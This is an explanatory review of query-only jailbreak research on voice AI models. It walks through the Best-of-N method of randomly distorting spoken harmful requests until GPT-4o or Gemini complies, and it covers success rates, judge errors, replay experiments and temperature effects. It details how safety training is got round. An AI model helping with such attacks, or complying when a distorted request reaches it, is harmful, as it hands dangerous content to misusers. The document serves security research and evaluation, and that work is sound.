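# Query-Only Attacks on Commercial Voice Modes such as GPT-4o and Gemini

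## Voice modes and what a query-only attacker can see

A voice mode is a product or programming interface that lets a person speak to an AI model and get an answer, usually in speech. OpenAI offers one in ChatGPT and sells others to software developers, and Google does much the same with Gemini. Both companies train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with a request its safety training should make it refuse.

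Some ways of finding jailbreaks require a copy of the model, but a query-only attack requires only the ability to send audio and read or hear the answer, which any customer has. The attacker never sees the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves), its gradients (which show how a small change to the input would shift the output) or the probabilities behind each piece of the answer. Researchers have tried two main kinds of query-only attack on voice models. In Best-of-N, the attacker sends randomly varied versions of one spoken request until one succeeds or the budget runs out. Gradient-free search uses the scores of earlier inputs to choose the next one. Both depend on what happens to the sound once it reaches the company's servers.

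### From sound to answer

The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models. A speech-to-text model transcribed the user's words, a language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the chain was slow and could lose information at each handover. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026), lists tone and pacing among the cues that such systems ignored. An attacker who adds street noise or raises the pitch of the speech can change the answer only by changing the words in the transcript, which the language model receives as if they had been typed.

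A speech-native model takes in the sound itself. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, lay out the usual design. A front end converts the waveform into a time–frequency representation, roughly a chart of how much energy each pitch carries at each moment. Further operations shorten that chart into a sequence of audio tokens, each covering a short stretch of the recording; the clips in one of their analyses averaged 60. An encoder then mixes information across these stretches and passes the result to a language model, together with any text prompt. The language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

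P(y₁…yₗ | x, t) = ∏ P(yᵢ | x, t, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the audio, t the text prompt and y the answer. The audio appears in every factor on the right. A faster or noisier recording of the same sentence is a different x, so it can change the probability of every token in the answer, including the tokens that would begin a refusal. Attacks can exploit this by changing only the sound of a request and keeping its words the same.

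OpenAI has described its voice models only in outline. It says Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature built on GPT‑4o, processed and generated audio within a single model. The feature still worked in turns, and the model began its reply only after a small detector registered silence. OpenAI's current family of voice models, GPT‑Live, drops the detector and listens while it speaks.

GPT‑Live also splits the work between two models. A voice model carries the conversation and delegates harder questions to a background model, which was GPT‑5.5 at the July 2026 launch. Developers who build on GPT‑Live choose the background model themselves, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes it as a text model. The current design therefore handles conversation natively in speech, but handles delegated questions with something closer to the old chain.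 If a harmful request triggers delegation, a distortion of the sound acts directly on the voice model and reaches the background model only through whatever the voice model passes on. This is an inference from the architecture, not a measured result, but it is a reason for caution in applying findings on GPT‑4o to its successors, because in GPT‑4o one model both took in the sound and composed the reply.

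The voice path also still uses text. The ChatGPT display and parts of the analytics and safety infrastructure work on separate written messages, so a server cuts the continuous speech into turns with the help of partial transcripts, as Uberti and Malkani explain.

### What comes back, in the API and in the app

A developer API lets a program send audio and collect the reply, so a script can make thousands of attempts with nobody speaking. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used this route in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which contains the most cited experiments on repeated sampling. OpenAI's GPT‑4o Realtime API, which also powered Advanced Voice Mode, returned both synthesized speech and text, and the team scored the text. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash accepted audio and returned only text. Later interfaces also return text. GPT‑Live‑1 supplies a transcript of the incoming speech and the text of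 its response, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash live preview* lists audio, video and text as inputs and audio and text as outputs.

The weights and gradients stay on the company's servers. OpenAI's announcement of GPT‑Live‑1 for developers mentions no token probabilities among the outputs. Some interfaces to text models do return them, and an attacker could use them to see how close the model came to a different answer. A query-only attacker doesn't have this information.

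Refusals also reveal little. A model may decline in words. In GPT‑Live, the surrounding system can also intervene while the model is speaking. OpenAI says that it can steer the reply somewhere safer, show a safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. The caller can observe these responses but can't tell from them which component intervened or whether the attempt nearly worked.

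The consumer app is a narrower channel. A person speaks into a microphone, hears the answer and sees its text on the screen. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, states that each user can have only one voice conversation at a time. Usage allowances depend on the plan. The page also warns that the saved transcript may not match what either side said, so someone who judges an attack from it could score an answer that differs from the one the model gave.

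The API and the app also differ in their settings. In the API, the developer writes the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, while in the app the company writes it. Google's API came with an optional safety filter, which Hughes and colleagues switched off because they reasoned that anyone intent on misuse would do the same. Their Gemini figures therefore reflect the model's training without that filter, and results from the API may not hold for the app. Some evidence suggests that the two diverge even under one model name. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* reports that the API version of GPT‑Live‑1.1 improved on its predecessor in eight safety categories, while the ChatGPT version got significantly worse in four sensitive ones. The Spanish-language outlet took this from another site's reading of OpenAI's documentation, so the claim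 is third-hand.

### Requests, attempts, judges and temperature

A request is one harmful question from a test set, and an attempt, or query, is one sending of that request to the model. Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests, direct questions from a public collection called HarmBench, which human speakers read aloud. Success rates in this field usually count requests, not attempts. If a model refuses a request 499 times and complies once, the request counts as a success at a budget of 500 attempts.

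A judge, which can be a person or a model, reads each answer and decides whether the voice model complied with the harmful request. In the Best-of-N experiments, the judge was GPT‑4o, following HarmBench's grading instructions. Automatic judges make mistakes, and repeated sampling gives them thousands of chances to do so, so the researchers also checked every flagged answer by hand. They set a fairly low bar, counting an answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete. The audio experiments capped answers at 200 tokens. The judge is part of the attacker's setup, not the product under attack, and an attacker working alone can judge the answers by listening to them.

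Sampling temperature explains why identical attempts can end differently. For each next token, the model computes a score z for every candidate, and software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the first token has a 90% chance of opening a refusal and a 10% chance of opening a helpful reply. About one attempt in ten then starts helpfully. At T = 0.5, that share falls to about 1.2%. As T approaches 0, the software picks the most likely token, and the same clip should get the same answer every time, apart from small irregularities in the computation. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* ran its audio attacks at temperature 1.

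### Where query-only access ends

Gradient attacks, unlike query-only attacks, require access to the model's internals. The attacker downloads an open model, picks the opening of a reply that would signal compliance, and computes how to change each instant of the waveform to make that opening more probable. He adjusts the clip slightly and repeats the process. In *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) did this for 1,000 steps on four open models, adjusting a piece of text alongside the sound. The combined attack succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as an attack on sound or text alone. Many models convert sound into spectrograms with code that gradients cannot pass through, so the researchers chose models where this problem was less severe and rewrote some of the numerical code.

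An attacker who has a model's weights also gets much more information than one who can only send queries, and can see which moments of a recording matter and concentrate on them. In Qwen3‑Omni, an open model, Fang and colleagues found that 16% of the audio tokens carried 90% of the gradient energy. Attacks on the same model that updated only a quarter of the tokens succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 87% for attacks that updated the whole clip. A query-only attacker can find the moments that matter only by trial and error, if at all.

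One of the simplest query-only attacks is to send the same clip 500 times and rely on the randomness of sampling. The attacker changes nothing between attempts and learns nothing from them. Hughes and colleagues ran this attack as a baseline on their undistorted recordings of 159 requests, at temperatures 1 and 0, which comes to as many as 79,500 attempts for each model and temperature.

In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises a clip on an open model and sends it to a closed one. If the attacker sends it only once, the closed model's owner sees a single attempt from a customer with ordinary access, and the attack would count as "black-box" on one reading of that common label. It is not query-only, however, because the attacker used the open model's gradients to choose the clip, hoping the target shares the same weakness. The distinction matters in practice because nearly all the computation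 runs on the attacker's own hardware. Per-minute pricing and caps on attempts therefore barely limit the attack, and a curve of success against the number of attempts does not describe it. Whether such clips work on closed voice models is a separate empirical question, and Krishnan and colleagues tested only open models.

A person who rephrases a refused request and tries again is running a query-only attack, even without an algorithm, because they can only send inputs and see outputs. Each new phrasing counts as another attempt at the same request, provided the judge scores the answer against the original question. Unlike Best-of-N on speech, this attack changes the words, and attacks by wording alone would work as readily on a chained system as on a speech-native one.

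### Which voice models are on offer in late 2026

Most published measurements are of products that their makers are withdrawing or have already replaced. ChatGPT's default voice option is now Live, which runs on GPT‑Live‑1.1 for most paying subscribers and on a variant called GPT‑Live‑1.1 Quip for free users and those on the cheapest plan. Users can still choose Advanced, the successor to GPT‑4o's voice mode in name and function, or Standard, which transcribes speech before it generates a reply. OpenAI will retire both on 11 December 2026 and move their remaining users to Live.

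OpenAI's API follows a different release schedule. GPT‑Live‑1 opened to developers on 10 September 2026, and version 1.1 followed on 19 November, as Diario TI reported. OpenAI also continues to offer an older line of speech-to-speech models. Its main model, GPT‑Realtime‑2, came out in May with OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), and OpenAI now recommends version 2.1 as the replacement for GPT‑4o's realtime model. That GPT‑4o model remains available until OpenAI shuts it down on 20 January 2027, and some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterwards. The *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum gave an earlier shutdown date, 23 July 2026, for several dated previews of GPT‑4o's audio models. After January, outsiders will mostly be unable to rerun the GPT‑4o experiments on the model that produced them.

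Google's newest live model is Gemini 4 Live, which is already in the Gemini app and is rolling out to developers through the Gemini Live API, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. It replaces Gemini 3.8 Live, which was only weeks or months old. Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) had presented that model on 15 September as the company's most advanced for live dialogue, in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*. Google will remove the live version of Gemini 2.5 Flash from its cloud platform on 13 December 2026, though Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* notes that models may remain available through the separate Gemini API.

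Gemini 1.5, the other subject of the 2024 experiments, is from an earlier generation than all of these. It processed speech input natively but returned no speech to the researchers, and Google now compares its live models with Gemini 3.8 Live. Success rates on Gemini 1.5 are evidence of how a method works on a speech-native model, but only weak evidence of how it would work on Gemini's current voice mode.

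## Repeated sampling of randomly distorted speech

Hughes and colleagues discovered Best-of-N while testing the safety of speech models without access to their internals. Simple changes to a recording, such as speeding it up, adding noise or switching to another accent, had rarely turned a refusal into an answer. More exotic methods did no better. Gemini 1.5 models interpreted a message in Morse code as a series of beeps, and they refused when a typed question asked how to use a weapon identified only by a recording of its sound.

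The successful method was to apply several distortions together, pick their strengths at random and keep trying. Hughes and colleagues posted it as a preprint on 4 December 2024 and revised it two weeks later. A version with one more author appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

### The loop

Best-of-N starts from one recording of a harmful request. Before each attempt, a program draws six random numbers, one for each kind of distortion: speed, pitch, volume, background speech, background noise and background music. It applies all six changes to the whole clip and sends the result to the voice model. If a judge finds the answer harmful, the program stops and counts the attack as successful. Otherwise it draws six new numbers and tries again, until it reaches the query budget N.

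Suppose the first random distortion produces a slightly fast, low-pitched clip with faint music behind it, and the model refuses. The second clip might be slow and quiet with someone else talking in the background, and the model refuses again. The 340th clip may sound no odder than the others, but this time the model gives its first harmful answer.

The program uses the answers only to decide whether to stop. It doesn't record which distortions came close or favour settings that resemble an earlier success, so the attempts are independent and could run in any order or all at once. This also makes the method easy to build, since the attacker needs only ordinary sound-processing software and a judge.

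The program always applied the distortions in the same order, because a pitch change made after adding music would shift the music as well. It used one recording each of background speech, noise and music, and varied only how loud each was relative to the request. The researchers fixed these choices so that they could study which distortions worked, and they say they did little to optimise them. Random distortion might therefore achieve higher success rates than they reported. In one short comparison, with up to 480 attempts per request on Gemini 1.5 Flash, six kinds of distortion worked better than four.

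The team chose distortion ranges meant to keep the request intelligible, but the loop doesn't check each clip, and some random settings probably garble the speech. When the researchers varied speed alone, success fell close to zero at the fastest settings, which they attributed to speech that was hard to understand. Garbling does little to hinder a Best-of-N attacker, because an unintelligible clip wastes one attempt out of thousands.

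The success rate follows from the point at which each request breaks. Let nᵢ be the number of the first attempt at which request i gets a harmful answer, and let R be the number of requests. The success rate at N is then

ASR(N) = (1/R) · Σ 1[nᵢ ≤ N]

where 1[nᵢ ≤ N] equals 1 if the request broke within N attempts and 0 if it did not. (ASR here stands for attack success rate, not automatic speech recognition.)

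The value of nᵢ depends partly on luck, since the distortion that broke a request on attempt 3,000 could as easily have come up on attempt 40. Running the whole experiment many times would have been expensive, so Hughes and colleagues reshuffled the recorded attempts 100 times and averaged the results. This smooths the success rate at smaller budgets but doesn't change it at the full budget, which includes every recorded attempt regardless of order. The headline rates therefore come from a single run against each model, and a second run would probably have broken a somewhat different set of requests.

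### 159 requests, up to 7,200 attempts each

For the main audio experiment, the data company Surge AI collected human recordings of the 159 HarmBench requests. The team attacked three closed models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT‑4o through OpenAI's Realtime API. For comparison, they also attacked DiVA, an open speech model built on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

Each request had a budget of 7,200 attempts, or up to 1,144,800 attempts on each model. The actual totals were lower because sampling stopped at the first success, but requests that never succeeded used their whole budget. On GPT‑4o, those requests alone account for more than 300,000 attempts.

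The table compares the results for speech with those the same team obtained by distorting typed requests, also at 7,200 attempts. The last column gives the false positive rate, which is how often the automatic judge flagged an answer but people then disagreed.

| Model | Success rate, speech | Success rate, text | Judge's false positives, speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 61% | 14% |
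| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 48% | 11% |
| GPT‑4o | 71% | 87% | 2% |
| DiVA (open) | 87% | not tested | not given |

Hughes and colleagues report the success rate on GPT‑4o speech as 71% in their results section and 72% in their introduction, a difference that doesn't affect the argument. The two figures may differ by only one request, since 113 broken requests out of 159 is 71.1% and 114 is 71.7%. The abstract of the NeurIPS version doesn't include a success rate for audio, so it doesn't settle which figure is right.

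Both Gemini models were more vulnerable to attacks in speech than in text, and the reverse was true of GPT‑4o. The comparison is loose because the text attack scrambles and alters letters, which has no exact counterpart in sound, and because the Realtime API is a different product from the text version of GPT‑4o. Still, the results suggest that speech is not always easier to attack than text, and that safety training on text does not carry over intact to speech, at least for Gemini.

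The 71% rate covers 159 requests from HarmBench's "standard" set, which leaves out copyright requests and those that depend on an accompanying context. Some ask for help with weapons or hacking, and others ask for graphic descriptions of violence, phishing emails or slanted political posts. Every request has the same weight, so the attack could have a high success rate on a model that wrote all the violent fiction but refused every weapons question. It was much harder to get models to comply with some requests than others, and the hard ones tended to be the same across models.

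In their acknowledgements, the researchers thank two people for access to OpenAI's voice API and for engineering support with it. The attack still counts as query-only because it used only inputs and outputs, but an outsider in late 2024 could not have relied on the same help to send hundreds of thousands of spoken requests.

### Identical clips and single distortions

Because sampling is random, repeated attempts alone could explain a high success rate after 7,200 tries. To test whether distortion helped, Hughes and colleagues compared Best-of-N at 500 attempts with their baseline of identical, undistorted clips at temperature 1.

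Within 500 attempts, sending randomly distorted clips with Best-of-N succeeded on 3 times as many requests as resending identical clips did on GPT‑4o, and 4.75 times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These gains are near the lower end of the study's range for typed requests, where distortion multiplied success by 3.5 to 22.

The ratios also limit how much repetition alone could have achieved. Best-of-N's success rate after 500 attempts can't exceed its rate after 7,200, so identical clips broke at most about 24% of the requests on GPT‑4o (71% divided by 3) and about 12% on Gemini Pro (59% divided by 4.75). The true figures are lower because Best-of-N had not reached its final rate after 500 attempts. Repetition did break some requests, so one refusal is weak evidence that a model would refuse the same recording every time.

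The team sent identical clips only 500 times, so the experiment doesn't show how many requests would have succeeded with 7,200 identical clips. The 3-fold and 4.75-fold gains therefore hold for 500 attempts and shouldn't be applied to the headline rates.

A smaller test on Gemini 1.5 Flash supports the same conclusion. The researchers ran up to 480 attempts per request, applying the same distortion each time. Success still rose with the number of attempts, but much more slowly than when each attempt had a fresh distortion. Most of the benefit evidently comes from varying the distortion between attempts.

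Before Best-of-N, the team had measured the effect of each distortion separately, using a standard American female synthetic voice. They tested the six features listed above, the echo of various rooms, and other accents and tones of voice. Across all the models, the best single change raised the success rate on direct requests by only about 5 percentage points, or about eight requests out of 159. Changes in pitch and volume showed no consistent trend. Background speech rarely helped, probably because a second voice muddled the request.

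This test has less data for GPT‑4o than for the other models because OpenAI's rate limits let the team collect results for only 74 of the 159 requests. A 5-point difference on that model is about four requests and could easily be chance.

The researchers suggest that the models' training included ordinary changes of this kind, which would make sense for products meant to work in cars and kitchens. Someone who tested a voice model by playing it a fast version of each request, then a noisy one, would have concluded that distortion hardly mattered.

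The single-distortion figures, including the 5 points, show how many requests one fixed change breaks, while the Best-of-N figures of 59% and 71% show how many break under at least one of thousands of changes. The difference between them therefore can't be credited simply to combining distortions. A fairer comparison applies one random combination to every request. The team tested 480 such combinations on the two Gemini models, and none broke more than 4% of the requests. They also built fixed combinations by hand, adding the settings that had looked most promising one at a time. The best of these broke 5% of the requests on Gemini Flash and 8% on Gemini Pro.

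A particular combination of six distortions is about as weak an attack as a single distortion. Best-of-N succeeds because different random combinations work on different requests, and the attacker can try thousands for each request.

### What counted as a success

The rates depend on the low bar for success as well as on the models, because incomplete answers counted. Hughes and colleagues chose this bar because even a fragment of harmful information can be misused, and they add that most of the successes were comprehensive. But fragments and full answers count equally toward the rates. In one success they print, Gemini 1.5 Pro gives instructions for making a weapon, then breaks off to apologize and refuse. That answer would not count if the model had to finish helping.

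Answers also had to pass some mechanical tests before the loop would stop. The program ignored answers that had 50 words or fewer, did little more than repeat the request, or contained phrases suggesting that the model was trying to decode the input as a puzzle. The 200-token cap allowed very roughly 150 words, so a successful answer was typically about a paragraph. This is enough to show that the model was complying, but rarely enough to show whether a complete set of instructions would have been correct or useful.

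The loop stopped at the first flagged answer, so readers had at most 159 answers per model to check by hand. The judge was wrong about 2% of the time on GPT‑4o's spoken interface, 11% on Gemini Pro and 14% on Gemini Flash. These are presumably the shares of flagged answers that the readers rejected, since they read only flagged answers.

Much of the difference comes from how Gemini responded. Sometimes it asked what kind of story the user wanted, without supplying anything harmful. At other times it transcribed or captioned the clip, occasionally in Filipino, as if asked to describe the sound. A judge looking for harmful content can mistake a transcript of a harmful request for a harmful answer. The judge's reliability varied even more on text, where its false positive rate ranged from 1% on GPT‑4o to 43% on a version of Llama with an added safety defence.

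Hand-checking removed false successes from the totals, but it also introduced an undercount. When the judge wrongly flagged an answer as a success, the loop stopped before the attacker had used its full budget. The readers later reclassified the request as unbroken, though some of those requests would probably have broken with more attempts.

If 14% of the flagged answers from Gemini Flash were false alarms, the roughly 113 genuine successes came from about 131 flagged answers, and sampling stopped too early on about 18 requests. If the attack had eventually succeeded on all 18, the success rate would have been about 82%, the same as if every flagged answer had been counted as a success. The equivalent figure for Gemini Pro is about 66%, against the reported 59%, and GPT‑4o's rate would barely change. The reported Gemini rates are therefore probably somewhat low for the sampling budget, but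 they are the right figures to quote because a person confirmed every success.

Another reason to expect undercounting is that the readers checked only the answers the judge had flagged. If the judge missed a harmful answer, it counted as a refusal and sampling continued. A miss would lower the rate only if no later harmful answer to the same request was caught, which is more likely near the end of the sampling budget.

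Gemini was tested without its optional safety filter, which might have blocked some of the same requests or answers, so its score may instead be too high for a deployment that uses the filter. These results don't show how many the filter would have blocked. This caveat doesn't apply to GPT‑4o, so the equal 71% scores for GPT‑4o and Gemini Flash are less comparable than they look.

All the closed models in the experiment date from 2024. Before publishing, the team warned other AI developers about Best-of-N through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which gave the companies an early chance to prepare later models for it. In the NeurIPS abstract, Hughes and colleagues add OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to the systems that Best-of-N can break, but the only audio model they name is still Gemini 1.5 Pro.

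## Why a distorted request sometimes gets through

Best-of-N broke 59% to 71% of the spoken requests on three commercial models, although a single distorted clip almost never works. One explanation is that a few distortions produce sounds on which a model's safety training fails, so those clips get a harmful answer nearly every time they are played. Another is that every attempt has a small, independent chance of success, whichever distortion it uses, so an attacker who makes thousands of attempts eventually succeeds.

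If the model has weak spots, a successful clip should work again on replay and survive changes too small to hear, and its distortion should often work for other requests too. A program should also be able to learn which distortions succeed. If success is luck, a successful clip should do about as badly on replay as any other clip, and its distortion should have no distinguishing features. A developer could find weak spots and train the model to refuse there, and attackers could share recordings that hit them, but neither would have anything to reuse if success is luck.

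### Replaying the clips that worked

Hughes and colleagues took the clips that had drawn harmful answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash and sent each one 200 more times at temperature 1. On average, 15% of the replays succeeded. The median was about 2%, so half of the clips almost always failed, and the other half must have succeeded just under 30% of the time on average. In a similar test, typed prompts and images that had worked before succeeded more often than the clips, at 30% and 25%.

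A replay rate of 15% is far too low for weak spots to be the usual explanation, but higher than luck alone would produce. The team tested 480 random distortions on every request, for a total of 76,320 attempts, and later compiled a dataset of 902 successes from that work. If those all came from one model and one set of recordings, about 1.2% of attempts succeeded, and successful clips did about 12 times better on replay than an arbitrary clip, although the median successful clip did hardly better at all.

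Both figures make sense once the selection of clips is taken into account. Let p(d) be the chance that a request succeeds when it carries distortion d. A clip enters the replay test only by succeeding once, so the test favours clips in proportion to p(d). The expected replay rate is

r = E[p(d)²] / E[p(d)]

where E is the average over random distortions. If every distortion had the same chance, r would equal that chance. If each distortion either always worked or never did, r would be 100%. Now suppose that 3 distortions in 1,000 worked every time and the other 997 worked 2% of the time. Replays would then succeed 15% of the time on average, with a median of 2%, which is what the team found. Real chances surely vary more smoothly than this, but a few weak spots among many weak chances would fit the data.

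A few easy requests would also make some clips replay well and others badly. The test pooled clips of many different requests, so this pattern would appear if about one request in eight got a harmful answer under nearly any distortion, even with no weak spots. Telling the two explanations apart requires changing the sound of a successful clip while keeping the request the same.

### Small changes to a successful clip

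The team made several such changes, again on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Change to the successful clip | Replays that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| Same distortion applied again, giving a file that sounds identical | 9.7% |
| "Please" added before the request and "thanks" after it | 2.5% |
| Request sped up by 10% before the distortion | about a tenth of the original rate |

The second row is possible because the software that changes the speed doesn't produce exactly the same file twice. More than half of the waveform's values came out slightly different, though a listener would hear no change.

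Changing the speed by 10% cut reliability to roughly 1.5%, close to the 1.2% estimated above for an arbitrary clip. That change should have made little difference if the clips had worked because their requests were easy, so the clips that replayed well must have owed much of their success to their particular sound. Gemini Flash does seem to have weak spots, but very narrow ones. Reapplying the distortion preserved about two-thirds of a clip's reliability, while a speed change that a listener might barely notice removed nearly all of it.

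The result for "please" and "thanks" is harder to interpret because adding them changes the words of the request as well as its sound. It still suggests that a distortion's effect is not tied to the meaning of a request, since the polite version asks for the same thing.

Some open models have much broader weaknesses. Krishnan and colleagues found that playing random noise alongside a typed jailbreak made it work more often on Qwen2 Audio, and longer noise increased the effect. Neither noise nor silence had any effect on Gemini.

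### Do successful distortions have anything in common?

The best of the 480 distortions broke at most 4% of the requests (about six), which is no more than one would expect from luck. An average distortion, with a success rate of around 1%, would break one or two requests, and if all 480 were equally good, the luckiest would probably break between five and seven. There is therefore no sign of a distortion that works across requests.

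The team also checked whether some distortions work better on certain topics, for example whether slower speech works better on questions about hacking. They sorted the successful distortions into five groups and found that the requests within each group were not about similar things.

In a more demanding test, the researchers trained programs to predict which distorted clips would succeed. They paired each successful clip with a failed clip of the same request, which gave 1,804 examples, then trained on 70% of these and tested on the rest. The programs received the six random values that defined the distortion and a numerical summary of the original recording from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The AUC was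 0.65 with both inputs and 0.68 without the summary of the recording.

The recording could not help much with prediction, because each request contributed equal numbers of successes and failures. The useful signal came from the distortion values, and predictions were worst without them. A score of 0.68 is poor, but it shows that some distortions are more likely to succeed than others. Some of the signal may come from clips so garbled that the model couldn't understand them, which would be easy to identify as failures.

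Low scores are also weaker evidence against the weak-spot explanation than they seem. Even a predictor given every clip's exact chance of success could not reach an AUC of 1, because many of the successful clips got through by luck. The median successful clip worked on only 2% of replays, so it looks much like a clip that failed.

Hughes and colleagues reduced the six distortion values of successful clips to a three-dimensional map and found that the clips tended to sit close together. They suggest that models are more vulnerable to sounds further from the audio they were trained on. But the map contained only successes, so it can't show that failures lie elsewhere, and the algorithm that sorted the clips into five groups returns as many groups as its user asks for. When they mapped Whisper's encodings of successful and failed clips together, the two kinds were thoroughly mixed. This is also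 weak evidence, since Whisper is built to transcribe words and Gemini may respond to features that Whisper ignores.

The team asked Gemini Flash to describe successful and failed clips, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarise the descriptions. The successful clips were described as more "robotic" and monotone, and the failed ones as more varied and human. This is an interesting lead, but nobody measured whether the clips actually differ in this way.

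### Some requests are harder than others

The clearest pattern is that requests that were hard to break on Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to be hard to break on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team measured a request's difficulty as 1 − p, where p is the share of the 480 distortions that broke it. For human recordings, the correlation between the two models was 0.58, where 1 means that the difficulties move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Synthetic voices gave higher correlations, from 0.65 for a Portuguese accent to 0.92 for a nervous voice and 1.00 for a laughing one. The perfect correlation is suspicious. It could arise if the distortions broke only one or two of the requests in that voice, because those few would then determine the result.

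Text models show the same pattern. Difficulty rankings from different models typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. When the researchers reran GPT‑4o‑mini with different random seeds, the rankings correlated at only 0.78 and 0.86, so switching models often changed the ranking little more than repeating the experiment did.

What makes a request hard is less clear. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful typed requests to four small open models and found that they answered slightly more consistently when requests contained openly alarming words such as "hack" or "bomb". They were most consistent on requests about self-harm. Safety training probably covers such cases more thoroughly, though Larsen offers this as a hypothesis.

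The number of attempts needed to break a given request still often varied by more than a factor of ten. Chance alone could explain much of this variation. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking on each attempt, it will break within about 50 attempts one time in 20, and will take more than about 3,000 attempts equally often. A request that took 2,000 attempts on one run and 100 on another therefore did not necessarily become easier to break.

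### Temperature

At temperature 0, a clip with a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer should fail almost every time, because the model is more likely to refuse. Best-of-N should then succeed only if some distortions make compliance the most likely response.

When Hughes and colleagues reran Best-of-N at temperature 0, it still worked on every model, though less well than at temperature 1. For text, the attack success rate fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 (Gemini Pro). Sending the same typed request repeatedly at temperature 0 almost never worked on any model except Gemini Pro, which confirms that the variation in results came from the input.

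In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with sound on ten open audio models that always chose the most likely token. Direct spoken requests succeeded 7% of the time on average. When they tried 20 versions of each request, one clean and 19 with random changes to the waveform, the average rose to 22%. The gain varied widely by model, with success rising from 22% to 62% on Audio Flamingo 3 but only from 0% to 1% on Qwen3‑Omni. Successful clips were spread over many kinds and strengths of distortion, so the gains don't seem to come from a single trigger. The result shows that varying the sound can be enough to get a request through, but the models were open and mostly small, so it may not carry over to GPT‑4o.

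*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found that temperature mattered more for audio than for text or images. It speculates that audio models filter their input heavily, which would remove some of the variation that distortion adds and leave the attack more dependent on random sampling. Some evidence supports this. GPT‑4o appears to use voice activity detection, which picks out speech and may discard other sounds, and it often misidentified background noise and music. Both GPT‑4o and Gemini struggled to tell volume levels apart. Varying the volume would not help the attack if the change never reaches the part of the model that decides how to respond.

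The replay results are evidence against the guess that a filter strips out most variation, at least for Gemini. Differences too small to hear changed how often a clip worked, and Gemini detected background music at every volume the team tried.

A simpler account is that distorted speech rarely makes a harmful answer the most likely one. The 15% replay rate for audio, half the rate for text, suggests this, and clips like these would mostly fail at temperature 0. This account doesn't explain why audio differs from text. The comparison is also uneven because the audio runs stopped at 1,200 attempts and the text runs at 10,000, and the gap between temperatures might have narrowed with more attempts.

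More randomness doesn't always help the attacker. In a short test on Gemini Flash, attacks worked better at temperature 1 than at 1.2, and medium-strength distortions worked better than weaker or stronger ones. Presumably, weak distortions give the attacker too little variety and strong ones garble the speech.

### Is refusal a probability?

The results above suggest that each request has some probability of getting a harmful answer, and that a refusal is one outcome of a random draw. Many people instead think of safety training as a boundary between requests the model will answer and requests it will refuse.

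Under the sampling formula, safety training can make a harmful reply very unlikely but never impossible, because exp(z/T) is always greater than zero. In practice, a probability of one in a trillion is effectively zero, and many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which makes some replies impossible. Larsen ran each request 20 times on each model, at several temperatures, and the judge's verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests. Some of these changes were only between refusal and partial help, and a few were judging errors. Most requests got the same verdict every time, but 20 runs are too few to prove much, since a request that breaks once in 1,000 attempts would still get the same verdict in all 20 runs 98% of the time.

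The next premise, which has the best support, is that distortion changes the probability of compliance without changing what the speaker asks for. Distorted clips outperformed identical ones on both GPT‑4o and Gemini Pro, and small changes could make a clip succeed or fail. Text models behave similarly. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 of them in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* and found that 25 random changes per prompt significantly improved an attacker's chances.

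The same evidence can also support a boundary between prompts that work and prompts that fail, if the boundary is jagged enough. In the text experiments, most successful prompts replayed at temperature 0 either worked every time or never did. Each of these prompts was on one side of the boundary, and the outcome looked like chance only because the attacker chose prompts at random. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) also support this reading in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*. They added random noise to the numbers that represent a typed prompt inside six open models and broke all 100 test requests on every model, though a query-only attacker can't change those numbers. For five other attacks that made fixed changes, running the same attack more times did not raise the success rate, even at temperature 0.7. These tests used only 20 runs per request,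 whereas Hughes and colleagues found some additional successes by sending identical clips up to 500 times. Sampling does contribute to an attack's success, but the input seems to matter more.

The third premise is that each attempt is an independent random draw, which the design of Best-of-N largely guarantees. If this holds, it makes little difference to an attacker whether the chance comes from the model's sampling or from the choice of distortion. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) both build on this premise by giving each request its own fixed probability of success. The premise would fail if a provider responded to repeated attempts, for example by blocking the account.

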